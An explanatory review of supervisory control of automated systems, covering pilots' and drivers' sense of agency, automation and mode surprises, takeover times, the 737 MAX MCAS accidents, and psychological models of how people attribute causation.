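# Sense of agency and automation surprise in people who supervise automated systems

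## What a supervisor does, and what it means to feel in control

In supervisory control, a computer runs a process directly while a person sets its task, watches it work and steps in when necessary. Airline pilots work this way for much of a flight, while the autopilot holds course and altitude. Other examples are operators of nuclear and chemical plants, drivers whose cars stay in lane and keep their distance automatically, and, more recently, people who hand work to AI agents (AI systems that carry out a task through a series of actions, such as editing files or using websites). Here, a supervisor is anyone who watches an automated system and may correct, stop or replace its actions.

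Supervisors often see the system act before they have decided to do anything themselves. Two fields of research are relevant to this situation. Human-factors engineers study how people work with machines, including how automated systems surprise their supervisors. Psychologists study the sense of agency, which is the experience of causing and controlling one's own actions and, through them, events in the world. Berberian, Le Blaye and colleagues (2012), in *Sense of Control in Supervision Tasks of Automated Systems*, argued that human-factors engineering needed to draw on this psychological research, and pointed out that few aviation studies had examined how automation affects people's feeling of control.

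### From operating to supervising

*Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, defines automation as a device or system independently accomplishing a function that a human formerly carried out. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) argued that automation changes a person's work rather than simply replacing it, and can add new coordination work.

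In *Automation*, Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, divides a supervisor's work into planning, programming the computer, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening if necessary, and learning from experience. For a pilot, very little of this involves moving the aircraft by hand. The pilot plans a route, types it into the flight computer, watches the displays, works out why a reading looks odd, takes the controls if necessary, and enters the route differently next time.

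Monitoring is the main part of a supervisor's job. *The psychodynamics of human-machine interaction* likens the supervisor to someone who works through "a talented assistant". Monitoring matters because the supervisor has to know the state of the system before they can tell whether the assistant needs help. They have to look for this information, much of which a driver would get through their hands while steering.

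Automated systems vary in how much they take over from the person. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and their manipulators and introduced a ten-level scale that engineers still cite. At the lowest level, the person does everything. Around the middle, the computer proposes an action and carries it out if the person approves. One level higher, it acts unless they object within a limited time. At the highest level, it acts without involving the person.

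A machine can be highly automated in one respect and hardly at all in another, which a single scale of automation cannot show. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens therefore separated four functions (acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action, and implementing it) and let each range from fully manual to fully automatic. A collision warning that only sounds a buzzer automates the sensing and leaves the braking to the driver. A powered arm that copies the movements of a human hand does roughly the reverse, automating the movement and leaving the sensing to the operator.

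For questions of timing, it is more useful to divide the work slightly differently, into detecting a problem, choosing a response, preparing it and executing it. In a car with automatic emergency braking, sensors pick up the obstacle and a computer calculates the time to collision; the program selects braking; the system builds up pressure in the brake lines; and the brakes close. "Level of automation" here means how many of these steps the machine performs. Each step the machine takes over removes a point at which the person could have known what was coming. A driver who chooses to brake and leaves the execution to the car expects the braking, but if the car also makes the choice, the driver first notices the braking through the pull of the seat belt.

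### Feeling, judgement, control and responsibility

People rarely notice their sense of agency. Moore (2016), in *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?*, calls it phenomenologically thin, meaning that someone who reaches for a cup is barely aware of feeling in charge of the reach. The sense of agency has two layers. The feeling of agency is the immediate, unreflective sense that a movement is "mine" or "not mine" as it happens. The judgement of agency is the considered answer to "did I cause that?", which researchers usually collect on a rating scale. Synofzik, Vosgerau and Voss (2013), in *The experience of agency*, hold that the judgement builds largely on the feeling but also draws on context, background beliefs and social norms.

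The layers can therefore conflict. In Moore's example, a person alone in a room acts, and the result does not match what the movement should have produced, so it feels foreign. But because nobody else is there, the person concludes "that must have been me."

It is less clear how separate the layers are. *Exploring implicit and explicit aspects of sense of agency* says that both their existence and their relationship are debated. *Influence of voluntary action and outcome valence on the sense of agency* cites earlier experiments in which indirect measures of agency, such as people's estimates of a time interval, did not correlate significantly with direct ratings. The two kinds of measure may reflect different processes. But in some of those experiments, two indirect measures also failed to correlate with each other, so the measures may simply be noisy. In either case, a result from one measure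 cannot substitute for a result from the other.

A person's feeling of having caused an event can differ from their later judgement about what caused it. Suppose a van stops short in front of a car with automatic emergency braking. The car begins to brake, the driver presses the pedal a moment later, and the car halts a metre from the van. The car slowed as she pressed and nothing felt out of place, so she may well feel that she stopped it. Then a dashboard message reports an automatic emergency stop. Asked who stopped the car, she now says that the car did.

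Actual control is the degree to which the outcome depends on what the person does, whatever the person feels, so it differs from both of these. We can test for it by varying the person's action and seeing whether the outcome changes. If the car would have stopped at the same spot without the driver pressing the brake, her press contributed nothing. But if a firm push on the accelerator would have cancelled the braking, she had a kind of control, the power to veto, and she exercised it by leaving the accelerator alone. Much of a supervisor's control takes this form, and someone could easily have it without feeling much.

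Moore collects cases in which people feel control that they do not have. In the 1960s the sociologist Henslin spent some weeks among cab drivers in St. Louis who played craps, a dice game, and saw them throw hard when they needed high numbers and gently when they needed low ones. Many of the buttons at pedestrian crossings in New York do nothing, because timers run the lights, but most people who press them fail to notice, no doubt partly because the light eventually changes. People may equally fail to feel control that they do have. For example, a pilot enters an altitude before take-off, and twenty minutes later the aircraft levels off there. The pilot's entry determined the altitude, but the pilot may have little feeling of having made the aircraft level off.

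Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian (2022) note in *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* that a person may feel that they initiated an action and still have no effective control over its course. They expect the reverse problem with automated systems. People mostly attribute the initiation to the machine, and it is unclear whether operators can feel in control of the effects of an action the machine started. They add that this feeling of control may be illusory, and that designers could deliberately induce the illusion to keep operators engaged, though they would weigh that benefit against the ethical objections.

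Responsibility is the last of the four. Other people assign it, based on roles and rules at least as much as on who performed the action. If the car had hit the van, the police would have spoken to the driver. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human machine system performance* (2014) calls turning active controllers into passive monitors a questionable design choice, especially because society still holds the monitor responsible for what the system does. Sheridan lists the diffusion and abandonment of responsibility among the ways automation alienates its users. Psychologists often call the sense of agency a foundation of moral and legal responsibility, which is plausible for ordinary actions. The connection is less clear in supervision, because a supervisor may have to answer for an action that they did not start, barely felt, and could have prevented only by reacting quickly.

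### One timeline, three orders

Whether the system or the supervisor acted first matters to all of this. After an event occurs, the supervisor notices, reaches the point at which they would have decided what to do, and then intervenes. The system can act at almost any point after the event. The table shows three possible timings for the driver behind the van, using invented times in seconds.

| | Person decides first | Almost together | Machine acts first |
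|---|---|---|---|
| Van stops short | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Driver notices | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Driver decides, or would have decided | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Driver's foot reaches the brake | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Car brakes by itself | 1.5, if at all | 1.0 | 0.3 |

When the person decides well before the system does, there is little doubt about who caused the action. For example, if a driver decides to brake and does so, the car at most adds some force.

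The case in the middle column is hard to classify. The driver has decided to brake and is moving her foot to the pedal when the car brakes by itself. She intended to brake before the car acted, but the car acted before she did, and the outcome is exactly what she wanted. She has good grounds both for taking the credit and for refusing it, and a timing difference of a tenth of a second gives her little basis for deciding.

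When the car acts first, the driver may notice the braking before she notices the van. She then has to work out why the car braked. If she finds the van, the braking makes sense. If the car braked for a shadow, she keeps looking for a hazard that isn't there while deciding whether to let the braking continue.

In this last column, the driver may never reach a decision of her own once the car has braked, because nothing is left to decide, or the braking itself may prompt one. So nobody can observe when she would have decided. A researcher can estimate this from occasions when the machine did nothing, or can ask her, though her recollection may be wrong.

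In a cockpit, or with an AI agent working through a long task, these moments can be seconds or minutes apart. They can still come in any of the three orders, but people may not interpret a gap of a minute the way they interpret a gap of a tenth of a second.

### Losing track of the system

The timeline gives the driver 0.4 seconds to notice the van in every column, which is optimistic for a driver who is only watching. People who only watch a system tend to lose track of it and are slow to recover control, which engineers call the out-of-the-loop problem. Pagliari and colleagues write that these operators have trouble detecting errors or failures, understanding the system's current state, and working out what to do next. A driver with this problem would notice the van, decide what to do and intervene later than the timeline shows.

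Berberian and colleagues list three usual explanations: vigilance declines when signals are rare, people grow complacent about a computer that is nearly always right, and they lose awareness of the situation because they take in information passively and get different feedback than they would from manual work. One remedy is to share each task between the person and the machine. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored such intermediate levels of automation, on the reasoning that an operator who still does part of the work will keep track of the rest.

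Pagliari and colleagues review driving studies in which people using automation responded poorly to danger. In an emergency, drivers using cruise control took significantly longer to brake than drivers who were managing their own speed. Some of that delay could be mechanical, since a driver who isn't using the accelerator may rest their foot further from the brake. A mechanical delay is less likely to explain the result of a second study, in which drivers failed to stop the vehicle from crashing into an object in its path even though a monitoring system had successfully reminded them to hold the wheel and look at the road.

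Berberian and colleagues suspect that what was missing was agency. They quote an older worry about pilots and automation, "who is in control now, the human or the machine?", and treat it as a serious question about how people work. It raises two narrower questions, which are whom the supervisor credits with an action after the system has acted, and whether the answer affects how well the supervisor intervenes.

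Berberian and colleagues hypothesized that people perform better with systems that give them a stronger sense of agency, but they left testing this as the next step. Ten years later, Pagliari and colleagues still described the sense of agency as a potential mediator between automation and poor performance. By then they had indirect evidence, including findings that people monitor events under their own control more effectively than other events, and that brain activity associated with monitoring the consequences of an action weakens when the sense of agency does.

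But a simpler explanation also fits this pattern. Automation gives people less to do, which could both lower their sense of agency and slow their interventions, without the first causing the second. Telling the two explanations apart requires changing how much control people feel they have without changing how much they actually have.

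## How automated systems surprise their supervisors

Supervisors often realize they have lost track of an automated system only when it does something odd. Engineers call it an automation surprise when a system does something its supervisor did not expect, or fails to do something the supervisor expected. In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) drew on interviews, surveys and simulator studies with airline pilots, and listed the questions pilots ask at such moments, including "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?"

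A mode is a state of a machine that determines how it responds to a given input or event. Andre and Degani (1997), in *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, use the example of a universal remote control. Someone presses the "VCR" button and starts a film. The phone rings and they press "mute", but the television stays loud because the remote does not respond to television commands in VCR mode. Nothing on the remote shows its mode, so the person has to remember which mode button they pressed last. Giving a command that suits one mode while the machine is in another is called a mode error.

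The remote changes mode only when somebody presses a button. An aircraft's autopilot can also change mode by itself.

### How a surprise develops

*Analysis of Automation Mode Confusion with Brazilian Airline Pilots* (Albano, Fregnani and de Andrade, 2022) describes three kinds of mode change. In a commanded change, the pilot presses a button and the new mode starts at once. In an automatic conditional change, the pilot arms a mode and the autopilot switches to it later, for example when the aircraft crosses the radio beam that leads down to the runway. An uncommanded change happens without the pilot's direct involvement, often to keep the aircraft within safe limits, such as its maximum speed.

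Changes in vertical navigation (VNAV) are especially hard to follow. VNAV guides the aircraft along a path that the flight computer calculated using the forecast wind. If the actual wind is different, the autopilot can abruptly switch from holding the path to holding a speed, and the aircraft leaves the path without any input from the pilot.

Woods and Sarter, building on earlier work with Charles Billings, describe how a change like this turns into a surprise. It starts when the system is set up to do something other than what the pilot thinks. This mismatch can come from a mistyped entry or from an indirect mode change, which results from a combination of the pilot's earlier inputs, the system's internal logic and its sensor readings.

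The cockpit displays the new mode, but not prominently. The flight mode annunciator, a strip at the top of the main flight display, shows it as a code of two to four letters. Albano and colleagues cite research in which crews typically looked at this strip less than 5% of the time. In an essay included in Sarter and Woods's *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (1993), Woods calls the wider problem a keyhole effect, in which people have to follow a large, changing process through one small screen.

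The pilot still believes the autopilot is in the old mode, and the aircraft may fly for some time as if it were. Then it passes the point where it should have begun to descend, or climbs through the altitude where it should have levelled off. Woods and Sarter found that crews discovered most mismatches from the movement of the aircraft rather than from the displays. By then, the crew may have too little time to recover.

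Researchers consider the risk of automation surprise greatest when the system acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the supervisor doesn't fully understand it, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. None of these conditions requires a malfunction. Some designers responded to these incidents by pointing out that the system had "performed as designed", but the crew's surprise could be just as reasonable even if that was true.

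### The machine and the supervisor's picture of it

State machines make this account exact. A state machine has a set of states, a set of events, and a rule that gives the next state for each state and event. Let δ(s, e) be the state that the machine enters when event *e* occurs in state *s*, and let r(s) be what an observer can see the machine doing in state *s*, such as coasting or holding a speed.

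The supervisor's understanding is a second state machine, with fewer states. When event *e* occurs in state q, this second machine moves to state γ(q, e), and in each state the supervisor expects to see behaviour x(q). Both machines start together and run on the same events. While the system's actual behaviour r(s) agrees with x(q), nothing seems wrong, even if the supervisor is mistaken about the automated system's internal state. A surprise occurs at the first event after which the two behaviours disagree.

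Now suppose that one state *q* in the supervisor's picture covers two machine states, s₁ and s₂, and that some event *e* leads to different behaviour from each:

r(δ(s₁, e)) ≠ r(δ(s₂, e))

The supervisor's picture gives only one expectation, x(γ(q, e)), which can match at most one of the two behaviours. So if the machine can be in either state while the picture is in *q*, the supervisor can be surprised, whatever rule they use. To prevent this, the supervisor needs another state in the picture and a way to tell which of the two states the machine is in.

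Supervisors of complex systems have to simplify, and much of what they leave out makes no difference to them. Treating several machine states as one does no harm if the machine would respond the same way in each of them to anything that can happen next.

The supervisor's picture of the machine can also fail when the machine responds to an event the supervisor doesn't notice, such as a wind change during a VNAV descent. The machine moves to a new state while the supervisor still pictures the old one.

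### A surprise from cruise control

Andre and Degani applied a state-machine analysis to an incident in which Degani was the driver. He was on a highway on a rainy night, in traffic moving at about 40 miles per hour. Bored and tired, he set the cruise control to 40. Several minutes later the rain stopped and the traffic sped up, so he pressed the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and drove at 60 for about ten miles.

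By the time he reached his exit, the driver had forgotten that the cruise control was on, and this type of car had no indicator to remind him. The exit ramp sloped down and then up, ending in a curve into a busy intersection. He took his foot off the accelerator to let the car glide, which worked until the speed fell to just below 40 and the cruise control started driving the car again. The jolt surprised him, and he lost control as the car sped into the intersection, which was luckily empty.

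The system has five states. The names below simplify those that Andre and Degani use.

| State | What controls the speed | How the system enters this state |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Driver | The driver switches the system off, from any state |
| On | Driver | The driver switches the system on |
| Speed stored | Driver | The driver presses the brake while the cruise control is engaged |
| Overridden | Driver | The driver presses the accelerator while the cruise control is active |
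| Active | Cruise control | The driver presses "set speed" or "resume", or the car slows to the set speed after an override |

Only one change in this system is automatic, from overridden back to active when the car slows to the set speed. Every other change requires the driver to press or move something. The next table shows the state of the cruise control, and Degani's picture of it, at each event of that night.

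| Event | Cruise control | Driver's picture |
|---|---|---|
| He sets the speed to 40 | Active | Active |
| He accelerates to 60 | Overridden | Overridden |
| He drives ten miles and forgets the setting | Overridden | Manual driving |
| He lifts his foot on the ramp | Overridden; the car slows | Manual driving; the car should slow |
| The speed falls to 40 | Active; the engine holds 40 | Manual driving; the car should keep slowing |

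The driver's mental model was wrong from the third row on, but the car's behavior was consistent with it until the last row. He grouped all four states in which the driver controls the speed as "manual driving". He could safely have merged off, on and speed stored, because the car responds to a lifted foot in the same way in all three. But he also included overridden, in which the car responds differently once it reaches the set speed.

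Forgetting is only part of the explanation. The cruise-control switches were in the same position whether the system was just on or was overridden. Andre and Degani note that even a driver who understood the system completely and accurately could not have told these states apart by looking at the controls. Such a driver could not see which of the two outcomes would follow from lifting their foot, so Andre and Degani call the combined human-machine system non-deterministic.

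The analysis deliberately leaves out memory, on the premise that the display alone should tell the driver what state the system is in. A driver who remembered overriding the cruise control would not have been surprised. The analysis therefore shows where a surprise is possible, but does not measure how often drivers forget. An indicator that distinguished "on" from "overridden" would remove the ambiguity if the driver looked at it.

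### How often it happens, and how well pilots understand it

De Boer and Hurts, in *Automation surprise*, surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots and estimated that each experienced about three automation surprises a year. The median pilot flew 28 flights a month, so this is roughly one surprise per hundred flights. De Boer and Dekker (2017), in *Models of Automation Surprise*, analysed the same survey further. In 90% of cases, the surprise did not put the aircraft into an undesired state, and only one pilot reported damage to the aircraft.

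Albano and colleagues put similar questions to 145 Brazilian airline pilots, who reported an average of about two mode confusions a year. Less experienced pilots were more likely to report them. Mode confusion was most common in the final stages of flight, and pilots found the VNAV modes the most confusing. The Brazilian figure may be lower because mode confusion is only one kind of automation surprise. Both surveys rely on pilots' memories, so they leave out mismatches that pilots never noticed.

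In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe tested how well pilots understand the systems that surprise them. They gave 202 airline pilots written descriptions of events in which a properly working autoflight system had done something unexpected, and asked for as many explanations as each pilot could think of. Each pilot completed one of two versions of the questionnaire, explaining three of the five events, including the take-off event. They could use 178 of the questionnaires.

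The researchers accepted an explanation if it named an accurate cause, even if the pilot did not describe how it produced the behaviour. The percentages below are for pilots who gave only acceptable explanations of an event.

| What the aircraft did | Why | Pilots with only acceptable explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Flew through the radio beam that marks the runway's centreline | It approached the beam too sharply to turn in time within its programmed limits | 83% |
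| Kept climbing after the pilot selected a new, lower altitude | The autopilot had begun to capture the old altitude and no longer accepted the change | 49% |
| Flew straight ahead after take-off although the pilot had selected a turn | The autopilot holds the take-off track until the aircraft reaches a certain height | 48% |
| Failed to join the approach to a newly assigned runway | The runway change left a gap in the flight plan, so the aircraft kept its last heading | 29% |
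| Missed the required altitudes during a VNAV descent | Meeting them depended on its position, height and speed, in a calculation hidden from the pilot | 21% |

The percentages in the results range from 21% to 83%. The abstract gives the range as 19% to 86%, but 19 and 86 are numbers of pilots.

Pilots did best at explaining an event they could have experienced while flying by hand, overshooting the runway's centreline after approaching it too sharply. About half could explain why an autopilot stops accepting a new altitude, which resembles nothing in manual flight. In state-machine terms, the pilot has one state, "climbing to the selected altitude", for two machine states, one that accepts a new altitude and one that does not. The events with the lowest scores depended on how the flight computer stores and uses its data, most of which pilots cannot see.

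Flight experience, experience with automation, and the source of a pilot's automation training made no detectable difference. This suggests that pilots do not fill the gaps in their understanding just by flying more. But the results probably understate how well pilots understand automation in general. The events were unusually difficult because the researchers chose them partly from earlier reports of surprises, and some did not apply to the aircraft a given pilot was flying.

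### From noticing to diagnosis

Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, analysed 234 reports that US airline crews submitted to a voluntary incident-reporting system in 2012 after being surprised by automation. In 64% of them, the aircraft's speed or position had changed substantially before the crew noticed. Pilots detected the problem first in 78% of cases, but when the aircraft went off course, air traffic controllers noticed before the pilots 63% of the time.

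In the Dutch survey, 89% of pilots said they had noticed the surprise themselves, and none said a controller had. The difference may come from how the researchers collected the cases. A pilot whose controller has just asked why the aircraft is off course has good reason to file a report, whereas the Dutch pilots described the last surprise they could remember.

Once pilots notice the mismatch, they have to work out what the machine is doing. De Boer and Dekker compared two accounts of what goes wrong in a pilot's thinking. In the complacency account, people trust the automation too much and stop checking it, and even one contrary experience can reduce their trust considerably. In the sensemaking account, pilots fit what they see into their current understanding until the discrepancy becomes too large, and then look for a new understanding.

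Of the 180 pilots who described a surprise, 59% said it had not changed their trust in the automation at all, and only 9% reported a marked loss. De Boer and Dekker conclude that the sensemaking account fits better than the complacency account, and the finding on trust does count against complacency. They also point out that most pilots noticed the problem unaided and few blamed too much trust. This evidence is weaker, because a complacent pilot might never notice a surprise to report, and people may be reluctant to name complacency as a cause of their difficulties.

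Diagnosis also becomes harder as the situation gets worse. Woods and Sarter observe that trouble in the aircraft gives the crew more information to process, and that a poorly designed system requires extra attention at these same times. Surprise may also interfere with a pilot's thinking. Field, Boland and colleagues (2018) warn in *Startle Effect Management*, a study for the European aviation regulator, that startle and surprise can harm pilots' performance in many ways.

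In the US reports, pilots who had been using automation switched to manual control in 45% of cases and used some form of automation to recover in the other 55%. Many corrected the entry or selected a less complex mode. Taking over completely gives a pilot the most direct control, but the pilot must then fly the aircraft while working out what went wrong.

### How long drivers take to take over

Drivers of partly automated cars usually have less time to take over than pilots do. Some cars can drive themselves under limited conditions and signal the driver to take over when the system reaches its limits. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) reviewed 100 articles on these handovers in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*. They define takeover time as the interval between the car's signal and the driver's first conscious input, which researchers usually identify from a small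 turn of the steering wheel or a press on the brake.

Across earlier studies, drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to take over from the automation, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Within studies, some drivers also tend to need much longer than average, so a car that allowed only the average time would not give them enough.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, analysed 129 studies and found that drivers took over faster in urgent situations and considerably more slowly when they had been using a handheld device. Age had no clear association with takeover time. A later analysis of 51 studies, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, instead links urgent requests to slower takeovers. Liang and colleagues note that experiments differ in many ways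 at once, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one factor and may explain the disagreement about urgency.

In the analysis of 51 studies, faster takeovers were associated with harder acceleration and braking, more wandering within the lane and moderately more crashes. Drivers can turn the wheel before they understand why they need to take over. Researchers often give drivers seven seconds between the takeover request and the point where the system reaches its limit, but Liang and colleagues cite evidence that drivers are still poorly aware of the situation with that much time. Using the periods that earlier studies recommended, the team calculates that drivers need about six seconds on top of the takeover time.

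Results from the road also differ from those in simulators. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers recorded in real cars, which averaged 1.14 seconds. The drivers may well have been trained testers watching for problems, so an ordinary driver looking at a phone should not be expected to match them.

Even the simulator figures probably understate how long drivers take to respond to an automation surprise, because takeover time is measured from the car's takeover request, and in a surprise there may be no request. In the analysis of 51 studies, alerts were associated with takeover times about 65% shorter, which would make a takeover without an alert nearly three times as long. The driver on the highway ramp got no alert, and his first warning was the car's acceleration.

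### The 737 MAX

Aircraft designers also have to estimate how quickly and well people will respond. Boeing's estimates for one system on the 737 MAX proved wrong in two fatal accidents. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined these estimates in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), using the preliminary accident reports and Boeing's safety documents.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier models, in redesigned housings. The engines and housings tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counteract this. When the pilots were flying manually with the flaps retracted and a sensor indicated too high an angle, MCAS tilted the stabilizer, a surface on the tail, to bring the nose down.

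The pilots could stop or reverse this movement with switches on their control wheels. But if the measured angle stayed too high, MCAS moved the nose down again five seconds later. A pilot who had just corrected the aircraft couldn't tell from the stabilizer during those five seconds whether this would happen, and might think that the problem was over when it had only paused.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a left angle-of-attack sensor that read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The control column began shaking to warn of a stall, and the captain's instruments showed a lower speed and altitude than the first officer's. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS, an automated flight-control system, moved the stabilizer nose-down for ten seconds. The crew corrected it, and MCAS acted again. This stopped for almost two minutes while the flaps were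 extended, then continued until the end of the flight, with more than 20 nose-down movements in the last six minutes. The crew did not fully counter the last few, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same sensor fault. After several nose-down movements, the captain used two cutout switches to disconnect the motor that moves the stabilizer. When he reconnected it, the problem came back almost immediately, which showed him that disconnecting the motor gave him control. He disconnected it again, and the crew adjusted the stabilizer by hand for the rest of the flight.

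After the accident, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told crews to use the cutout switches if this happened, and to leave them in the cutout position for the rest of the flight. Four months later, on 10 March 2019, a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 failed and MCAS again pushed the nose down. The crew discussed the cutout switches, and the flight data suggest they used them. But the stabilizer was still out of position, and the pilots had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. About half a minute before impact, the data show two brief electric adjustments, which suggests the switches were back in their normal position. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

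Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement of the stabilizer and could counter it with the normal controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed they would immediately adjust the aircraft to relieve the force on the controls and follow the procedure they had memorised for such a failure. Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would. It did not simulate the faulty sensor that could cause this movement, so the test pilots did not have to deal with the shaking control column or the conflicting speed and altitude readings.

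The NTSB found that the crews on the three flights responded differently from one another and from what Boeing had assumed. It concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts could affect pilots. The investigators had no experiment comparing crews with and without the extra alerts, so they could not measure their effect. In a statement about the report, the NTSB stressed that it was not analysing the pilots' actions, which was a task for the accident investigations.

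All three crews responded to the first nose-down movement within seconds, so this case differs from a mode change that nobody notices. The crews had no quick way to tell which of the many warnings mattered or that the movement would keep returning.

### Surprise and the sense of agency

An automation surprise occurs when a supervisor wrongly predicts what the machine will do. Many psychologists think the brain produces the sense of agency partly by comparing the expected and actual results of a person's own movement. However, someone can predict their own movements perfectly and still be wrong about what an autopilot will do.

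One pilot in the Dutch survey described entering a new approach into the flight computer while already on an approach, which can make the aircraft turn back towards the point where the approach starts. The pilot said "It is clear why it happens", but that it is still surprising for a fraction of a second. The pilot's own entry causes the turn, so a pilot can be surprised by it and still correctly judge that they caused it.

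Pilots may not always recognize that their own inputs caused a surprise. When De Boer and Dekker asked Dutch pilots what had caused their most recent surprise, the pilots blamed a system malfunction in 63% of cases and a wrong manual input much less often. Trippe and Mauro traced 66% of the surprises whose origin they could identify to pilots' errors in operating the system, often while trying to follow an instruction from air traffic control. If the two groups of surprises were similar, many pilots were blaming the machine for the results of their own errors. But the cases came from different countries and were collected differently, so some of the Dutch pilots may have been right.

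People can also lose the feeling of control without being surprised. A commuter whose car slows down at the same bend every morning knows when it will happen, but may still feel that she has nothing to do with it. The Lion Air crew may have faced a far more serious version of this. After a dozen nose-down movements they had good reason to expect another, but predicting it did not give them control of the aircraft.

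None of these surveys included a question about how much control pilots felt. De Boer and Dekker's question about trust comes closest, but people can trust a machine without feeling in control of it, and vice versa. An experiment could separate surprise from agency by making the machine's response to a command harder to predict, while leaving the outcome just as dependent on the command. If people then felt less in control, surprise would have reduced their sense of agency without changing their actual control.

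## How the mind works out who caused an event

Psychologists have three main accounts of how the brain produces a sense of agency. In the comparator model, the brain uses the signals that control movement. In the theory of apparent mental causation, it uses what the person was thinking just before the event. In cue integration, it uses any evidence about who acted and gives more weight to the more reliable evidence. All three are difficult to apply to supervisors, because a supervisor may think a great deal about what a machine should do next without moving.

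### Comparing predictions with results

The comparator model began as an explanation of how people control their movements. Moore explains that the brain would react slowly if it could correct a movement only after sensing an error. So it also predicts the movement's result.

Schreiner, Neszmélyi and colleagues (2025), in *Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency*, trace the steps for someone who wants to turn on a light. The brain works out a motor command, here a reach towards the switch. It sends the command to the arm, and sends a copy to a forward model, a mechanism that predicts what the person will perceive as a result. The brain then compares the prediction with what the person actually perceives. In symbols, if *u* is the command, *f* the forward model and *s* what the person perceives, the prediction error is:

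e = s − f(u)

People feel agency when the error *e* is close to zero, and feel less as it grows. The error is large when a light stays off or comes on in the wrong colour.

*From action intentions to action effects* (Chambon, Sidarus and Haggard, 2014) reviews many experiments that fit this model. In a typical one, people moved a joystick while watching a virtual hand. When the virtual hand moved at an angle to their real movement, they were more likely to attribute the movement to someone else. Delaying the feedback had a similar effect.

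When a supervisor only watches, she issues no motor command *u*, so the forward model makes no prediction f(u) and the comparator cannot compute an error. She may know that the aircraft will level off at 10,000 feet, but she knows it from her understanding of the autopilot rather than from a motor prediction. Even when a pilot types in an altitude, the forward model can predict little beyond the feel of the keys.

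Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019), in *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, conclude that the comparator explains people's sense of controlling their own bodies, but usually not their sense of controlling outside events. When a driver and a car share control, the driver's sensory predictions rarely match the car's motion exactly. Wen and colleagues suggest that the driver's sense of agency may depend more on whether the car does what the driver intended.

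Schreiner and colleagues tested a similar idea in two experiments with 16 participants each. Participants moved a pen on a tablet to send an invisible cursor to a target on a screen, while a cloak hid their arm. The target then turned green for a hit or red for a miss, but the researchers sometimes gave false feedback after a hit or a near miss. Participants rated how responsible they felt for the target's colour.

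Participants felt more responsible when the target turned green than when it turned red, whether or not they had hit it. The comparator model, in which people judge agency by comparing the colour with a prediction from their movement, implies that participants who missed should have felt more responsible when they saw red, the colour a miss should produce. In the first experiment, the data favoured the goal-based model over the comparator model by a factor of more than 10¹¹⁶.

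That number overstates the evidence against the comparator. The false "hits" in the first experiment were movements that landed just outside the target, and people who can see neither their hand nor the cursor may not sense such a small error. The second experiment included larger misses, and the ratings still followed the goal. But these ratings are judgements of agency, and the comparator may explain only the feeling of agency. *The Forward Model*, a paper on the cerebellum's role in movement and agency, describes the prediction error as only one input to the judgement.

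### Inferring a cause from one's own thoughts

Suppose someone looks at a tree on a still day and thinks that a certain branch is about to move, and it does. If this kept happening, they would probably start to feel that they were moving the branch. Wegner and Wheatley (1999), in *Apparent Mental Causation*, argue that people come to feel that they move their own arms in much the same way. They infer that a thought caused an action when it meets three conditions:

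- **Priority:** the thought comes just before the action.
- **Consistency:** the thought matches the action.
- **Exclusivity:** the action has no other apparent cause.

Wegner and Wheatley could only estimate how soon before the action the thought has to come. One estimate is about three seconds, roughly how long people see an ambiguous drawing one way before it seems to flip. The other is about 30 seconds, roughly how long people can remember something without rehearsing it. On either estimate, a pilot who set an altitude twenty minutes ago would feel that they had caused the aircraft to level off only if they thought of the altitude again shortly beforehand.

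They tested the priority condition with 51 students. Each student sat opposite a confederate, someone working for the researchers who posed as another participant. Both rested their fingertips on a small board attached to a computer mouse, and together they moved a cursor around a picture of about 50 small objects. About every 30 seconds, the student heard music, the signal to stop the cursor. The student then marked a point on a line that ran from "I allowed the stop to happen" to "I intended to make the stop", and the researchers converted the mark to a score from 0 to 100.

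The student also heard words, supposedly as a distraction, and many of them named objects in the picture. On four trials, the confederate was secretly told to stop the cursor on a particular object, such as a swan. The student heard the object's name 30 seconds, 5 seconds or 1 second before the stop, or 1 second after it.

Students reported more intention when the word came 1 or 5 seconds before the stop than when it came 30 seconds before or 1 second after. Their intention ratings for these forced stops averaged 52 out of 100, close to the average of 56 for stops where the confederate let the student decide. Hearing an object's name did not seem to make students steer towards it. When they were free to stop anywhere, the cursor ended an average of 7.60 cm from a named object, and 7.83 cm from the same kind of object when they had heard an unrelated word.

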